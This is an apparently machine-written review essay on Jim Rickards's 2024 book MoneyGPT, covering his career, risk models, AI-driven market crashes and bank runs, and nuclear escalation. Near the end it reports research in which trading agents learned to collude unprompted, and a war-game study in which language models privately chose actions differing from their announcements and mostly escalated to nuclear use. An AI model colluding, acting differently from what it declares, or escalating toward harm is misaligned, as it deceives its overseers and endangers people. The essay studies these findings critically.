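# Jim Rickards's "MoneyGPT: AI and the Threat to the Global Economy" (2024)

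## Rickards's earlier work and the publication of "MoneyGPT"

*MoneyGPT* (2024) is a short book by James Rickards, an American lawyer and financial writer, on the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to markets, banks and national security. Rickards argues that AI will do its worst damage by working exactly as its makers intended. Programs that lack human judgment and all respond to danger in the same way, he argues, will turn a fall in prices into a crash and worry about a bank into a run. He argues that this lack of judgment also makes nuclear war more likely.

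Portfolio, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published Rickards's *MoneyGPT* in the United States on 12 November 2024, along with an audiobook of about five hours read by Rickards. Penguin Business published the British edition two days later, although the copyright page names a sister imprint, Penguin Life. Most of the book's argument predates the technology. Rickards had been writing about financial collapse for fifteen years and drew on experience going back to 1998.

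### Long-Term Capital Management

Rickards studied international economics and law, started as a tax lawyer at Citibank and became general counsel, or chief lawyer, of a large bond dealer. In the 1990s he took the same post at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two future Nobel laureates in economics. The fund looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Each bet earned little, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make its bets larger. At the end of 1997 it had about $30 of debt for every dollar of capital, according to *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, Fleming and Liu's history on the Federal Reserve's site. In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt. Investors moved to safer assets, the price gaps widened, and the fund lost 44% of its value in a month. On 23 September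 fourteen banks and brokerage firms put in $3.625 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund, after the Federal Reserve, which lent no money itself, brought them together.

Rickards's part in the 1998 bailout of Long-Term Capital Management is well documented. HuffPost's *Wall Street Vet Involved In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management Bailout* describes him as the top lawyer who negotiated the terms. Rickards (2009), in his written testimony to Congress, *The Risks of Financial Modeling*, and his publisher both use the grander title of "principal negotiator". Fleming and Liu do not name him.

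Rickards is the only source for the most dramatic part of the story. In CFA Institute's *The Incredible Untold Story about How the Financial World Almost Ended* (2013), he recalls a private meeting at which Peter Fisher of the New York Fed went through LTCM's positions, about $1.3 trillion in face value. According to Rickards, Fisher had expected the fund to wreck the bond market and now saw that it would wreck the stock market too. Rickards adds that without a rescue every stock market in the world would have closed. Fleming and Liu describe the danger more mildly, writing that if the fund's trading partners had all tried to get out at once, the fire sale could have harmed the economy. The two accounts agree on the mechanism, but because the rescue worked, no one knows how far the damage would have spread.

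Rickards drew two lessons from the episode that matter for *MoneyGPT*. In an interview with the magazine Square Mile about his 2019 book, he said that LTCM's 106 strategies all failed together because each was a bet that markets would stay calm, although on paper they could not all lose money at once. He also blamed the similarity of the partners, who had learned the same theories and had the same blind spots. He thought the fund would have done better to replace a couple of them with a landscape gardener.

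### Project Prophecy and the Pentagon war game

By Rickards's account, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked him after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help find out whether market data could warn of terrorism. The idea came from a belief that someone had bet on the attacks. Rickards told Square Mile that trading in put options on American Airlines and United Airlines, contracts that gain value when a share price falls, reached 286 times its daily average in the two days before the attacks.

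The official inquiries reached the opposite conclusion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found a sharp rise in these trades on 6 and 10 September, but its review, published by the National Security Archive (2010), found no evidence that anyone had traded on advance knowledge of the attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission, quoted in National Review (2004), one American institution with no conceivable tie to al-Qaeda bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September. It also bought 115,000 American Airlines shares on the 10th, a purchase that someone expecting an attack would be unlikely to make. Many of the puts on American came from readers of an options newsletter that had recommended them the day before.

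The project went ahead under the name Prophecy, or "Prophesy" in Rickards's books. According to OSINT Team's *Project Prophesy*, a summary of his account in *The Death of Money*, the software learned the normal pattern of trading in a share, flagged departures from it and looked for public news that could explain them. If it found none, it raised an alert. Rickards says that In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, paid for part of the work, and that in August 2006 the system gave a red signal on American Airlines shortly before British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners.

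His two accounts of that success are inconsistent. According to OSINT Team's summary, the book dates the signal to 7 August, three days before the police exposed the plot. In Square Mile, he says his partner rang about the signal on 10 August, the day of the exposure by the book's dating, yet he puts the warning "five days in advance". One correct warning would prove little anyway without a count of the false alarms. OSINT Team's summary also makes clear that the system played no part in stopping the plot, because British and Pakistani intelligence had been watching the suspects for months.

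The war game is better documented. On 17 and 18 March 2009, the Office of the Secretary of Defense held a two-day exercise at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in Maryland. A spokesperson for the laboratory told CBS News that it was the first purely economic war game held there. *Pentagon holds war game simulating world financial crisis* (Martin, 2009) relays a Politico report on how it worked. Five teams played the United States, Russia, China, East Asia and the rest of the world, and referees ruled on the effect of each move. The scenarios included the collapse of North Korea and a Chinese sale of dollar assets. China won, largely because the American and Russian teams spent the game damaging each other.

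TheBlaze's *Pentagon Has Been 'War Gaming' for Economic Disaster Since Early '09* (2010) names Rickards among the participants in the war games. He told an audience at the CFA Institute that he contributed a scenario in which Russia and China accumulate gold in a Swiss vault and have a London bank issue a new currency backed by it to rival the dollar.

### The case against value at risk

In September 2009 Rickards testified to a House subcommittee about the role of risk models in the financial crisis. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Risks of Financial Modeling* lists him alongside Nassim Taleb, the best-known critic of such models. His testimony is the most careful statement of the view of markets behind *MoneyGPT*.

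Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the most that a bank should expect to lose in a day, usually at a confidence level of 99%. If a bank reports a VaR of $200 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more. Rickards attacked three of its assumptions: that investors behave rationally, that tomorrow's price movement does not depend on yesterday's, and that price movements follow the bell curve, on which extreme events almost never happen. He challenged the third by pointing out that the American stock market fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987 and that several more upheavals followed within about twenty years, though on a bell curve each should happen perhaps once in a thousand years.

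He proposed a power curve instead, as the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had in the 1960s. On such a curve, the frequency of an event of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). If *a* is 2, a crash ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, but still realistically possible. Rickards combined this with the physics of critical states, in which a small disturbance can set off a chain reaction, as in a large enough mass of uranium. The size of the system then matters more than the initial disturbance. He compared the deregulated banks to a ship whose owners had removed the watertight bulkheads, so that one hole could sink it.

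The weak point in the testimony is its claim about how risk grows with scale. Rickards told the subcommittee that a tenfold increase in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) may raise risk ten-thousandfold. That would mean risk grows with the fourth power of size, and he gave no measurement to support it. A power curve, which shows how often events of each size occur, does not by itself show how the danger grows when the whole system does. For that step, Rickards relied mostly on the ship comparison.

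A reply in American Banker's *Viewpoint* argued that the models were not to blame, since no major institution, regulator or legislator had foreseen house prices falling by 20% to 70%. This seems a fair answer to Rickards's claim that the models were "the heart of the matter", because a bank that cannot imagine such a fall will misjudge its risk whichever probability curve it uses. However, the reply does not show that the bell curve is a sound way to model risk.

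Rickards proposed conventional remedies. He wanted to separate deposit-taking from trading, move derivatives onto exchanges, and cap leverage at 8 to 1 for banks and 15 to 1 for brokers. He also wanted "circuit breakers" to stop failures from cascading, chiefly a clearinghouse to net out what firms owe one another.

### Seven books before "MoneyGPT"

Rickards wrote his next books for a wider public. *Currency Wars* (2011) grew out of the war game and earlier Defense Department seminars, according to Publishers Weekly. In it, Rickards counts three periods in which countries fought by devaluing their currencies: 1921 to 1936, 1967 to 1987, and 2010 onward. He treats the latest as a threat to national security as well as to trade. *The Death of Money* (2014) forecasts the collapse of the international monetary system and presents attacks on markets as a form of warfare that can hurt an enemy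 more than sinking its ships. In *The New Case for Gold* (2016), Rickards answers the usual objection that the world has too little gold to back its money by arguing that there is always enough if governments set the price high enough to avoid deflation.

*The Road to Ruin*, also from 2016, combines complexity theory with a claim that a global elite is working towards "world money, world taxation, and world order". In *Aftermath* (2019), Rickards contends that the 2008 crisis was never resolved and that the Federal Reserve's support for share prices will lead to a larger crash. *The New Great Depression* (2021) attributes a slump lasting decades to the pandemic lockdowns. *Sold Out* (2022) covers broken supply chains and inflation, and again anticipates the end of the dollar.

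Reviewers tended to praise some parts of these books and criticize others. Kirkus Reviews (2016) wrote of *The Road to Ruin* that Rickards had "been crying Ragnarök for a long time" and that "the conspiracy theory stuff never goes away", but found the chapters on complex systems interesting and thought he made a good case for studying how people really think. Kirkus Reviews (2020) called *The New Great Depression* "a blend of alarmism, intrigue, and solid financial advice". The Financial Times reviewer, whom Blount quotes in *High-stakes economics and how it impacts our lives*, had been kinder to *Currency Wars*. He or she found its thesis plausible and well told, but expected Rickards's criticism to lose him many readers.

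Some evidence supports the charge of alarmism. The American Spectator's *Analyst Predicts Another Recession in 2014, Eventual Failure of the Dollar* reports a talk in which Rickards forecast a US recession that did not happen. Square Mile noted in 2019 that he had been predicting an imminent crash for at least three years, though he had also correctly predicted the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. His theory that crashes of any size can come at any time, from any cause, gives no basis for predicting the year of one, and Rickards himself told Congress that power curves have low predictive value.

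### What AI adds, and the plan of the book

"MoneyGPT" repeats many of these themes. It again describes markets as fragile systems in which selling causes more selling, with the 1987 crash still the main example, and finance as a weapon that states use against each other. Rickards's suspicion has shifted from central bankers and global elites to the media companies whose text trains the models and the technology firms that decide what counts as bias. The advice to investors again includes gold.

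In *MoneyGPT*, AI makes markets faster and their participants more alike. The partners of LTCM thought alike because they had the same education, and by 2008 the banks misjudged risk alike because they used the same kind of model. Rickards now expects a whole market to act alike because its participants rely on similar programs. In 2009 he thought the machinery was dangerous because its assumptions were wrong, but he now considers it dangerous even when it works properly. He therefore has less faith in safeguards, and describes a trading halt on an exchange as "a time-out but not more".

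Rickards lays out the book in the introduction:

- Chapter 1 covers capital markets, including funds that already use AI to pick stocks and the crash that could follow when programs trade against each other.
- Chapters 2 and 3 turn to banking, where panics build slowly and mostly out of sight.
- Chapter 4 moves to national security: AI on the battlefield, in the design of sanctions and in attacks on an enemy's markets, with particular attention to nuclear war.
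- Chapter 5 deals with censorship, bias and "confabulation", Rickards's preferred word for a model's invention of false details to fill a gap.

The conclusion is more hopeful. Rickards expects people to recognise the flaws before the convenience of the technology wins them over.

### The introduction's account of generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, and Rickards uses "AI/GPT" loosely to mean generative AI in general. Such a model learns from a very large body of text (its training set), then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Rickards traces the breakthrough to a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, "Attention Is All You Need". Earlier systems processed text one step at a time, whereas the paper's design, the transformer,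 processes many associations between words at once and so handles far more text with the same computing power.

Rickards thinks the problem lies in the training set. He compares two essays on Russia's annexation of Crimea from the magazine Foreign Policy, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He recognized ChatGPT's essay by the clichés in its first sentence and gave it a C+. He thought both essays were wrong about the war, and attributed ChatGPT's errors to the Western news reports it had been trained on. His general point, that a model's output depends heavily on its training data, is sound whether or not he is right about the war.

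*MoneyGPT* gets several technical details wrong. Rickards writes that ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 when it reached 100 million users in two months, and the publisher's page for the book likewise says that OpenAI released GPT-4 in November 2022. ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after those two months. Rickards also calls GPT-4 "one thousand times larger than GPT-3". He measures size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but his figures of 175 billion for GPT-3 and an estimated 1.7 trillion for GPT-4 differ only by a factor of about ten. By that estimate, GPT-4 is roughly a thousand times larger than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, so he may have compared the wrong pair.

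Other slips concern how the models work. Rickards explains "attention" as the ability to learn without rigid rules, but it is the calculation a transformer uses to weigh how much each word in a passage bears on the others. He writes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 "had access to the entire internet" through a collection of web pages called Common Crawl, but by his own figures the developers cut a sample of 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of it. These errors don't affect the argument about markets, which depends only on many programs reacting alike, but they are a reason to check the book's technical statements before relying on them.

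## How the book says AI will worsen market crashes and bank runs

Rickards bases his argument about markets on the fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what works for one person works when everyone does it. He usually illustrates it with a stadium crowd. A spectator who stands up gets a better view, but then the people behind stand up too, until everyone is standing and sees no more than before. Similarly, an investor who sells early in a panic, waits in cash and buys back near the bottom does well. But if everyone tries this at once, there are no buyers, and prices fall until the exchange closes.

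In Financial Sense's *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024), an interview from the week of publication, Rickards traces financial panics back to the collapse of two Florentine banking houses in the fourteenth century. His argument about AI is about what happens when investors let programs decide when to sell.

### Why the programs would sell together

In chapter 1, Rickards gives several reasons to expect programs owned by different firms to make the same decision without any coordination. Their designers learned the same theories at business school and use the same statistical methods. The programs have similar stop-loss limits (the prices at which they sell automatically), receive the same news at the same moment and train on the same websites. A model trained on a century of panics, in which those who waited lost the most, will output a decision to sell. The worst case comes when managers of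 trillions of dollars "all employ the same or similar AI algorithms in a risk management role", in the English wording reprinted in Sharp (2025), *The Hidden Dangers Of AI In Finance*.

In the panic of 1907, the banker J.P. Morgan locked his colleagues in his library overnight until they agreed on a rescue. Rickards thinks the next panic will be harder to stop because sell orders will arrive faster than the exchange can fill them, leaving no time for overnight negotiations.

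Rickards also argues that nobody would be left to buy in a crash. Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange used to have a specialist, a trader who could see all the waiting orders and in return had to buy when everyone else was selling. Those specialists are gone, and many active managers have been replaced by index funds, which track the market and must sell shares when their investors withdraw. A person might decide that prices have fallen far enough and look for bargains, but Rickards writes that no contrarian robots exist. That claim is too strong, because automated market makers and funds that bet on rebounds buy into falling prices every day, although they can usually pull back when the market becomes dangerous.

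Debt adds to the pressure to sell. In one of Rickards's examples, a trader controls $10 million of Treasury notes with $200,000 of collateral, so a 2% fall in their price wipes out the trader's stake. People in that position often hesitate or talk themselves into holding on, which Rickards thinks slows a panic. A program closes the position at the first sign of trouble, which protects its owner but adds to other investors' losses.

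Rickards's argument assumes that AIs with similar training will make identical decisions, which is doubtful. He himself observes that when many hedge funds adopt the same AI, they compete for the same trades until the profit disappears. That gives each fund a reason to trade differently. If everyone else sells by the same rule, a fund with another rule can buy cheaply.

### An illustration with ten funds

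Rickards accepts that programs will start selling at different price levels, but says this only delays the cascade, because each sale sets off the next. A small example, which is not his, shows when that is true. Suppose bad news lowers the market by 3%, and ten funds each have a program that sells once the total fall reaches a certain size. Each fund's sale lowers the market by a further fixed number of percentage points.

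| Triggers of the ten funds | Effect of each sale | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All at 3% | 1 point | 13% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% and so on up to 12% | 1 point | 13% |
| 3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30% | 1 point | 4% |
| 3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30% | 3 points | 33% |

If all ten funds sell when the market has fallen 3%, their sales add another 10 points to the fall. Triggers one point apart give the same result more slowly, as Rickards says, because each sale is just large enough to reach the next trigger. With triggers three points apart, the first fund's sale takes the fall to 4%, short of the next trigger at 6%, so the selling stops.

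The last row has the same widely spaced triggers but fewer buyers, so each sale moves the price three times as far and the cascade runs to the end. Variety among the programs therefore protects the market only while enough buyers remain to absorb each sale. Rickards claims both that the programs are alike and that the buyers have gone. These claims support each other, and he needs evidence for both.

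### The 1987 crash and Knight Capital

Rickards's main historical example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, which he blames in the introduction on portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses on a large holding of shares. By his account, the insurers had to buy put options after prices first fell. The sellers of those options protected themselves by selling shares short (selling borrowed shares), which pushed prices down further and led the insurers to buy more puts.

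The official inquiry led by Nicholas Brady described a more direct loop. Portfolio insurers mostly imitated the effect of a put, rather than buying one, by selling stock index futures (contracts on the future level of the market) according to a formula as prices fell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchange.

This version supports Rickards's argument better than his own does, since large institutions did sell by rule because prices had fallen. But the 1987 crash also weakens part of his case. Specialists with a duty to buy were still on the floor that day, and the selling overwhelmed them. The crash did not cause a depression, and the market was back at its old peak in about two years.

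Rickards's other example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In a February 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls that "seven, eight years ago" its system flooded the market with sell orders and nobody could find the kill switch. The incident happened on 1 August 2012, more than thirteen years before the interview. Knight had installed new software incorrectly, and its system sent out a stream of both buy and sell orders that the firm had not intended. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and needed a rescue within days.

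The episode shows how quickly automated trading can ruin a company. It is weak support for the argument in *MoneyGPT*, though, because Knight's system malfunctioned and the market as a whole barely moved. Rickards is worried about crashes caused by programs that are working properly at many firms.

### The crash of 2 December

Chapter 1 opens with a fictional crash. Nick Mera, who manages his own fortune in New York with help from a talking AI assistant called Sara, buys $10 million of Treasury notes, mostly with borrowed money. Two market manipulators in Majorca bet $1 billion against American shares and another $1 billion against Treasury notes. They then release a deepfake in which the chair of the Federal Reserve, "Ray Dowell", hints at an unexpected rise in interest rates. The business channels had not covered the real speech live, so they run the false clip without checking it.

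In the book's scenario, prices start to fall, and by 11 a.m. trading programs are driving the selling. Older programs sell a fixed share of their holdings at each further drop, while newer ones match the pattern to past panics and exit the market. A Chinese military hacking unit, which has been waiting to use a falling market as a "force multiplier", then sends false sell orders through Morgan Stanley's computers.

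Trading halts at 11:45 after the market falls 7%. Sell orders pile up during the pause. Within a minute of reopening, the market is down 13% and trading halts again. During the second pause, the manipulators post a press release on the Federal Reserve's website that confirms the fake speech. At 12:18 the market is down 20% and the exchange closes for the day. The manipulators leave with about $250 million.

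Nobody planned the whole crash. The manipulators did not know about the hackers, and the hackers did not know that the speech was fake. Rickards calls the crash an emergent property, meaning that no analyst could have predicted it exactly from its separate parts. For the same reason, no single person or firm could have stopped it.

Some of Rickards's figures are inconsistent. He puts the day's losses in shares at $10 trillion, or $40 trillion with derivatives, and writes that the larger sum exceeds the value of all listed shares. But if a 20% fall costs $10 trillion, the market was worth $50 trillion that morning. He also points out a few pages later that every trade has two sides, so much of the extra $30 trillion would be somebody else's gain, unless the losers went bankrupt and could not pay.

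The fake speech is the most believable part of the story. Rickards expects language models to give too much weight to the newest or most strongly worded text, which would make them easy to fool with invented news. People are easy to fool too. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial systems, describes an 1814 fraud in which a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death. The London market rose before the hoax was exposed.

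On 7 April 2025, while share prices were falling over new American tariffs, a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause, and shares jumped within minutes. According to a press release in The Manila Times (2025), an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse four days later, on 11 April. News channels passed on the false report before checking it, as they do in the book, but the White House soon denied it and the market gave up most of the gain. Rickards's crash depends on a much slower denial, as his Federal Reserve chair is travelling when the clip appears and does not face reporters until after the exchange has closed.

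### From the crash to the bank runs

Rickards distinguishes market panics, which are sudden and visible to everyone, from banking panics, which build slowly and stay mostly hidden from depositors and regulators until a bank runs short of cash.

Chapter 1 explains why the second kind is hard to see. A hedge fund knows what it has lost but does not have to report it at once. The trouble starts when the fund cannot meet a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral) and the lender begins to sell the fund's assets. Other firms may not hear of it until a day or two later. Even those that bet correctly can lose, like a gambler who wins at roulette but whose casino goes bankrupt before he can cash in his chips.

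In the story, the crisis reaches the banks through Morgan Stanley. The New York Stock Exchange insists that the bank pay for the hackers' trades, the bank refuses, and the exchange suspends it. Once the news leaks, lenders refuse to renew their loans and trading partners declare the bank in default. AI systems speed this up by scanning the news and searching thousands of contracts for the clauses that apply, a job that once took teams of junior lawyers. By evening Morgan Stanley is in receivership. Nick, who sold early and lost about $6 million, thinks he still has $30 million in cash until Sara tells him that his bank closed at six o'clock and that deposit insurance covers only $250,000.

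The contract search is the most original step in the scenario. Stop-loss programs existed in 1987, but they could not read a loan agreement.

The fallacy of composition also applies to deposits. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, Rickards writes that systems "designed to save depositors from bank runs will trigger them". A program that moves one client's money at the first bad rumour helps that client, but if a million programs did the same, they would drain the bank's deposits.

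In Chapter 3, Rickards asks what the depositors are trying to save. He uses the word "moneyness" because he thinks people no longer know what money is. In an interview in The Singju Post, he said that even the Federal Reserve has several definitions of money, and that money rests on trust. His example is the artist Marcel Duchamp, who sold about fifteen homemade bonds to pay for a roulette system that failed. Collectors now value the bonds at up to a million dollars each. If trust gives money its value, a convincing rumour can hurt a bank as badly as a real loss.

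The best evidence for his view of speed is the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had bought long-term Treasury bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Lipton and Pentland write in *Social media is rewriting the banking playbook* that customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day after prominent venture capitalists used Twitter and other social media to urge the companies they had funded to take their money out. In *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024) call the speed of that spring's withdrawals unprecedented and write that fast digital withdrawals also contributed to the failures of Signature Bank, First Republic and Credit Suisse. Rickards told the technology writer Bernard Marr that the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days instead of weeks or months.

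Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 fits Rickards's description of a banking panic fairly well, since the losses built up over many months and the run came all at once. But it is not evidence about AI, because the customers were people. Many came from one industry, they listened to the same investors, and they could move their money online, which was enough to cause a run without AI. Ordinary savers might come to behave the same way if similar programs managed their cash, but the 2023 run cannot confirm that prediction.

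### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in a market. The most relevant study is Hansen and Lee's 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*. Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Traders herd when they ignore their private information about what an asset is worth and copy other traders.

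The models herded less than people, mainly because they relied on their own information instead of following the market. According to Blockworks' newsletter *Thursday Links*, the models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles. This counts against Rickards's expectation that AI will reproduce human panic.

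Two other findings give Rickards's argument more support. When the researchers explicitly guided the models to maximize profit, the models herded when copying others was the best choice. Funds want profit from their trading programs, so this version may be closer to real use. Hansen and Lee accept that such herding still matters for financial stability. They also found that the models had inherited some human biases.

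The experiments also leave Rickards's main mechanism largely untested. Herding experiments of this kind give traders different private information and test whether they trust it. The programs Rickards describes don't need to copy one another, because they all receive the same news and have learned the same response to it. Ignoring the crowd steadies the market only if a program has information that the others lack.

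Other research suggests that trading programs can end up acting together. In slides from November 2025, Hansen and Lee note that earlier work expected AI to make trading more correlated, with collusion as one possible cause. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* describes a working paper from Wharton and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which trading programs learned to collude without being told to. This result supports Rickards's claim that joint behaviour does not require a mastermind, although colluding for profit is different from selling in a panic.

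### Whether AI adds anything new

A Goodreads reviewer objects that many of the disasters in Rickards's book depend on conditions that existed long before generative AI. The 2 December story largely supports this objection. Much of the damage in it comes from borrowed money, hacked computers, stop-loss orders and withdrawals from index funds, none of which requires a language model.

Rickards agrees that panics are old, but he told Bernard Marr that they now unfold faster, that AI amplifies them, and that they have a "recursive function", by which he means that programs react to price falls caused by other programs. This is a reasonable answer, but it holds only if programs that can sell without a person's approval control a large share of the money in the market. In June 2026 slides, Hansen and Lee describe possible futures ranging from AI that assists a human trader to AI that acts alone,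 and Rickards's cascade is close to the latter.

Rickards is inconsistent about how much control AI already has over trading. In the 2026 interview he says that AI is "now making most of the decisions". In Chapter 1 he is more cautious, writing that some hedge funds let AI buy and sell without human intervention, but that most of the AI in trading systems is simple and fairly harmless. He finds AI in almost every trading system because he defines it broadly enough to include an alert that a share has fallen 2%, or a refrigerator light that signals the need for a new water filter. His claim that AI is so widespread therefore doesn't show how many programs would sell by themselves in a crash.

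Rickards told his interviewer in The Singju Post that a global monetary crisis, caused by nervous banks lending less, was perhaps more likely than an AI crash and might come sooner. AI could then make the collapse worse.

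## The book on nuclear war, bias and invented answers

In chapter 4, Rickards extends his argument about markets to war. He writes that armies can use AI for battlefield work such as surveillance, targeting, jamming and logistics. Governments can use it to aim sanctions better by working out the second- and third-order effects of an oil embargo or a ban on chip exports. A state can also use it to wreck an enemy's markets, as the hackers try to do in the story of 2 December. Rickards expects citizens who lose their savings in such an attack to blame their own government.

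He pays most attention to nuclear weapons. A market crash needs many programs that react alike, but a nuclear war needs only two.

### The escalation ladder

In the 1960s the American strategist Herman Kahn pictured a conflict as a ladder leading from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) says the ladder has 44 rungs. Rickards told Financial Sense that nobody looks out of the window one morning and decides to start a nuclear war. One side provokes, the other responds with something stronger, and both move up the ladder. According to Rickards, Kahn advised recognising the ladder, pausing and climbing down.

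Rickards thinks a computer can learn the rules of escalation, such as matching a threat, exceeding it, or striking first if an attack seems likely, but not the sympathy and common sense that make people stop. If both sides relied on such machines, they could also reach all-out nuclear war before anyone had time to object, which he calls a "flash war". He therefore wants AI kept out of the nuclear kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting a target to firing at it.

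### Three Cold War cases

Rickards's evidence is three crises in which, he argues, people ignored the rules and prevented a war. He often gets the details wrong, but correcting them does not always weaken his argument.

Rickards writes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither Kennedy's nor Khrushchev's advisers urged de-escalation, "yet they both did it". That is too strong, because Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and a secret version of that trade helped end the crisis. The episode is better evidence for the value of having time to decide. Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the frantic first days and that Kennedy's team later dropped them.

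The second case is the false alarm of 26 September 1983. In his January 2024 article *Could AI Start Nuclear War?*, Rickards describes a Soviet radar system, codenamed Oko, that had "a primitive kind of AI" and reported five incoming American missiles. The screen flashed "LAUNCH", which he takes to be a computer-generated order to retaliate. In the book he writes that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, "disobeyed launch orders".

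The word on Petrov's screen meant that Oko, a satellite warning system, had detected an American launch. He had no launch order to disobey. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), his job was to monitor the computers that sifted the satellite data. He had to tell his superiors what the system had found, and the country's leaders would decide whether to fire. Rickards told Financial Sense that Petrov did not call his superiors, but by Petrov's own later account, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

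Petrov's judgment still mattered. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives the same reasons for it as Rickards does: five missiles were too few for a real attack, and the system was new and barely tested. If he had reported the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide how to respond, less than a month after their fighters had shot down a Korean airliner.

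The third case, Able Archer 83, was a NATO exercise that November that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Rickards says that a KGB computer system called VRYAN had already concluded that the United States was strong enough to attack. Claremont Review of Books' *nuclear autumn* describes VRYAN, or RYaN, as an intelligence operation, while *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) describes software built on false assumptions. It was both, since agents abroad looked for signs of an attack while a computer model compared the two countries' strength. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, reports that the model set American strength at 100. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 safe for their own side, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

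Rickards is least accurate about Leonard Perroots. He told Financial Sense that Perroots was a US Army general responsible for the war game, who called it off against orders when he saw Soviet bombers arming. Perroots was in the Air Force and served as intelligence chief of its European command. He did not run the exercise, which continued to its planned end, and he broke no order. When Soviet air units went on alert, his commander asked whether to raise the Western alert in response, and Perroots, whose job required him to give such advice, recommended waiting.

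The true story supports Rickards's argument fairly well. A program instructed to match the enemy's readiness would have done so, and the board concluded that the American officers had acted on instinct, without guidance. But luck also played a part, because Perroots did not know how alarmed the Soviets might be. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Simon Miles, for example, argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

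Even with the facts corrected, three cases are weak evidence of how reliable people are. Payne notes that we can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. If people had failed in one of them, few would have survived to compare the human record with a machine's.

### Whether computers can do abduction

Rickards explains Petrov's and Perroots's decisions as examples of abduction, the third form of reasoning described by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, and induction generalises from many examples. Abduction starts from a surprising fact. If an explanation would make that fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the explanation is true. Detectives reason this way when there are no witnesses.

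Rickards bases his claim that machines can't reason abductively on the work of the computer scientist Erik Larson, who argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody has a theory of abduction to program. Rickards goes further, telling Financial Sense that computers "have never been programmed to use abductive logic" and that programming them to do so is probably impossible.

The first half of that claim was already false. Harry Pople published a paper on mechanizing abductive logic in 1973 and went on to build software for medical diagnosis. Petrov's own inference is also easy to write as a calculation, here with invented numbers. Suppose false alarms are 100 times as common as attacks, and that one false alarm in ten shows about five missiles but only one attack in a thousand does. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 100, to 10,000 to 1.

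Those early programs could not think of an explanation that nobody had listed in advance, which is Larson's real point. Recent systems do much better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Working back from symptoms to the most likely disease is a standard example of abduction, so the premise no longer holds as Rickards states it.

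An AI system that diagnoses patients well is not necessarily safe in a nuclear command post. Medicine has millions of past cases to learn from, and usually an answer to check against. Singer observes that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, and that an enemy would try to fool the system by manipulating its inputs. The case for human control can rest on these problems, without assuming that humans have a kind of reasoning machines will never have.

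### War games with language models

Payne's study is the closest test of whether models climb the escalation ladder. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

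At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

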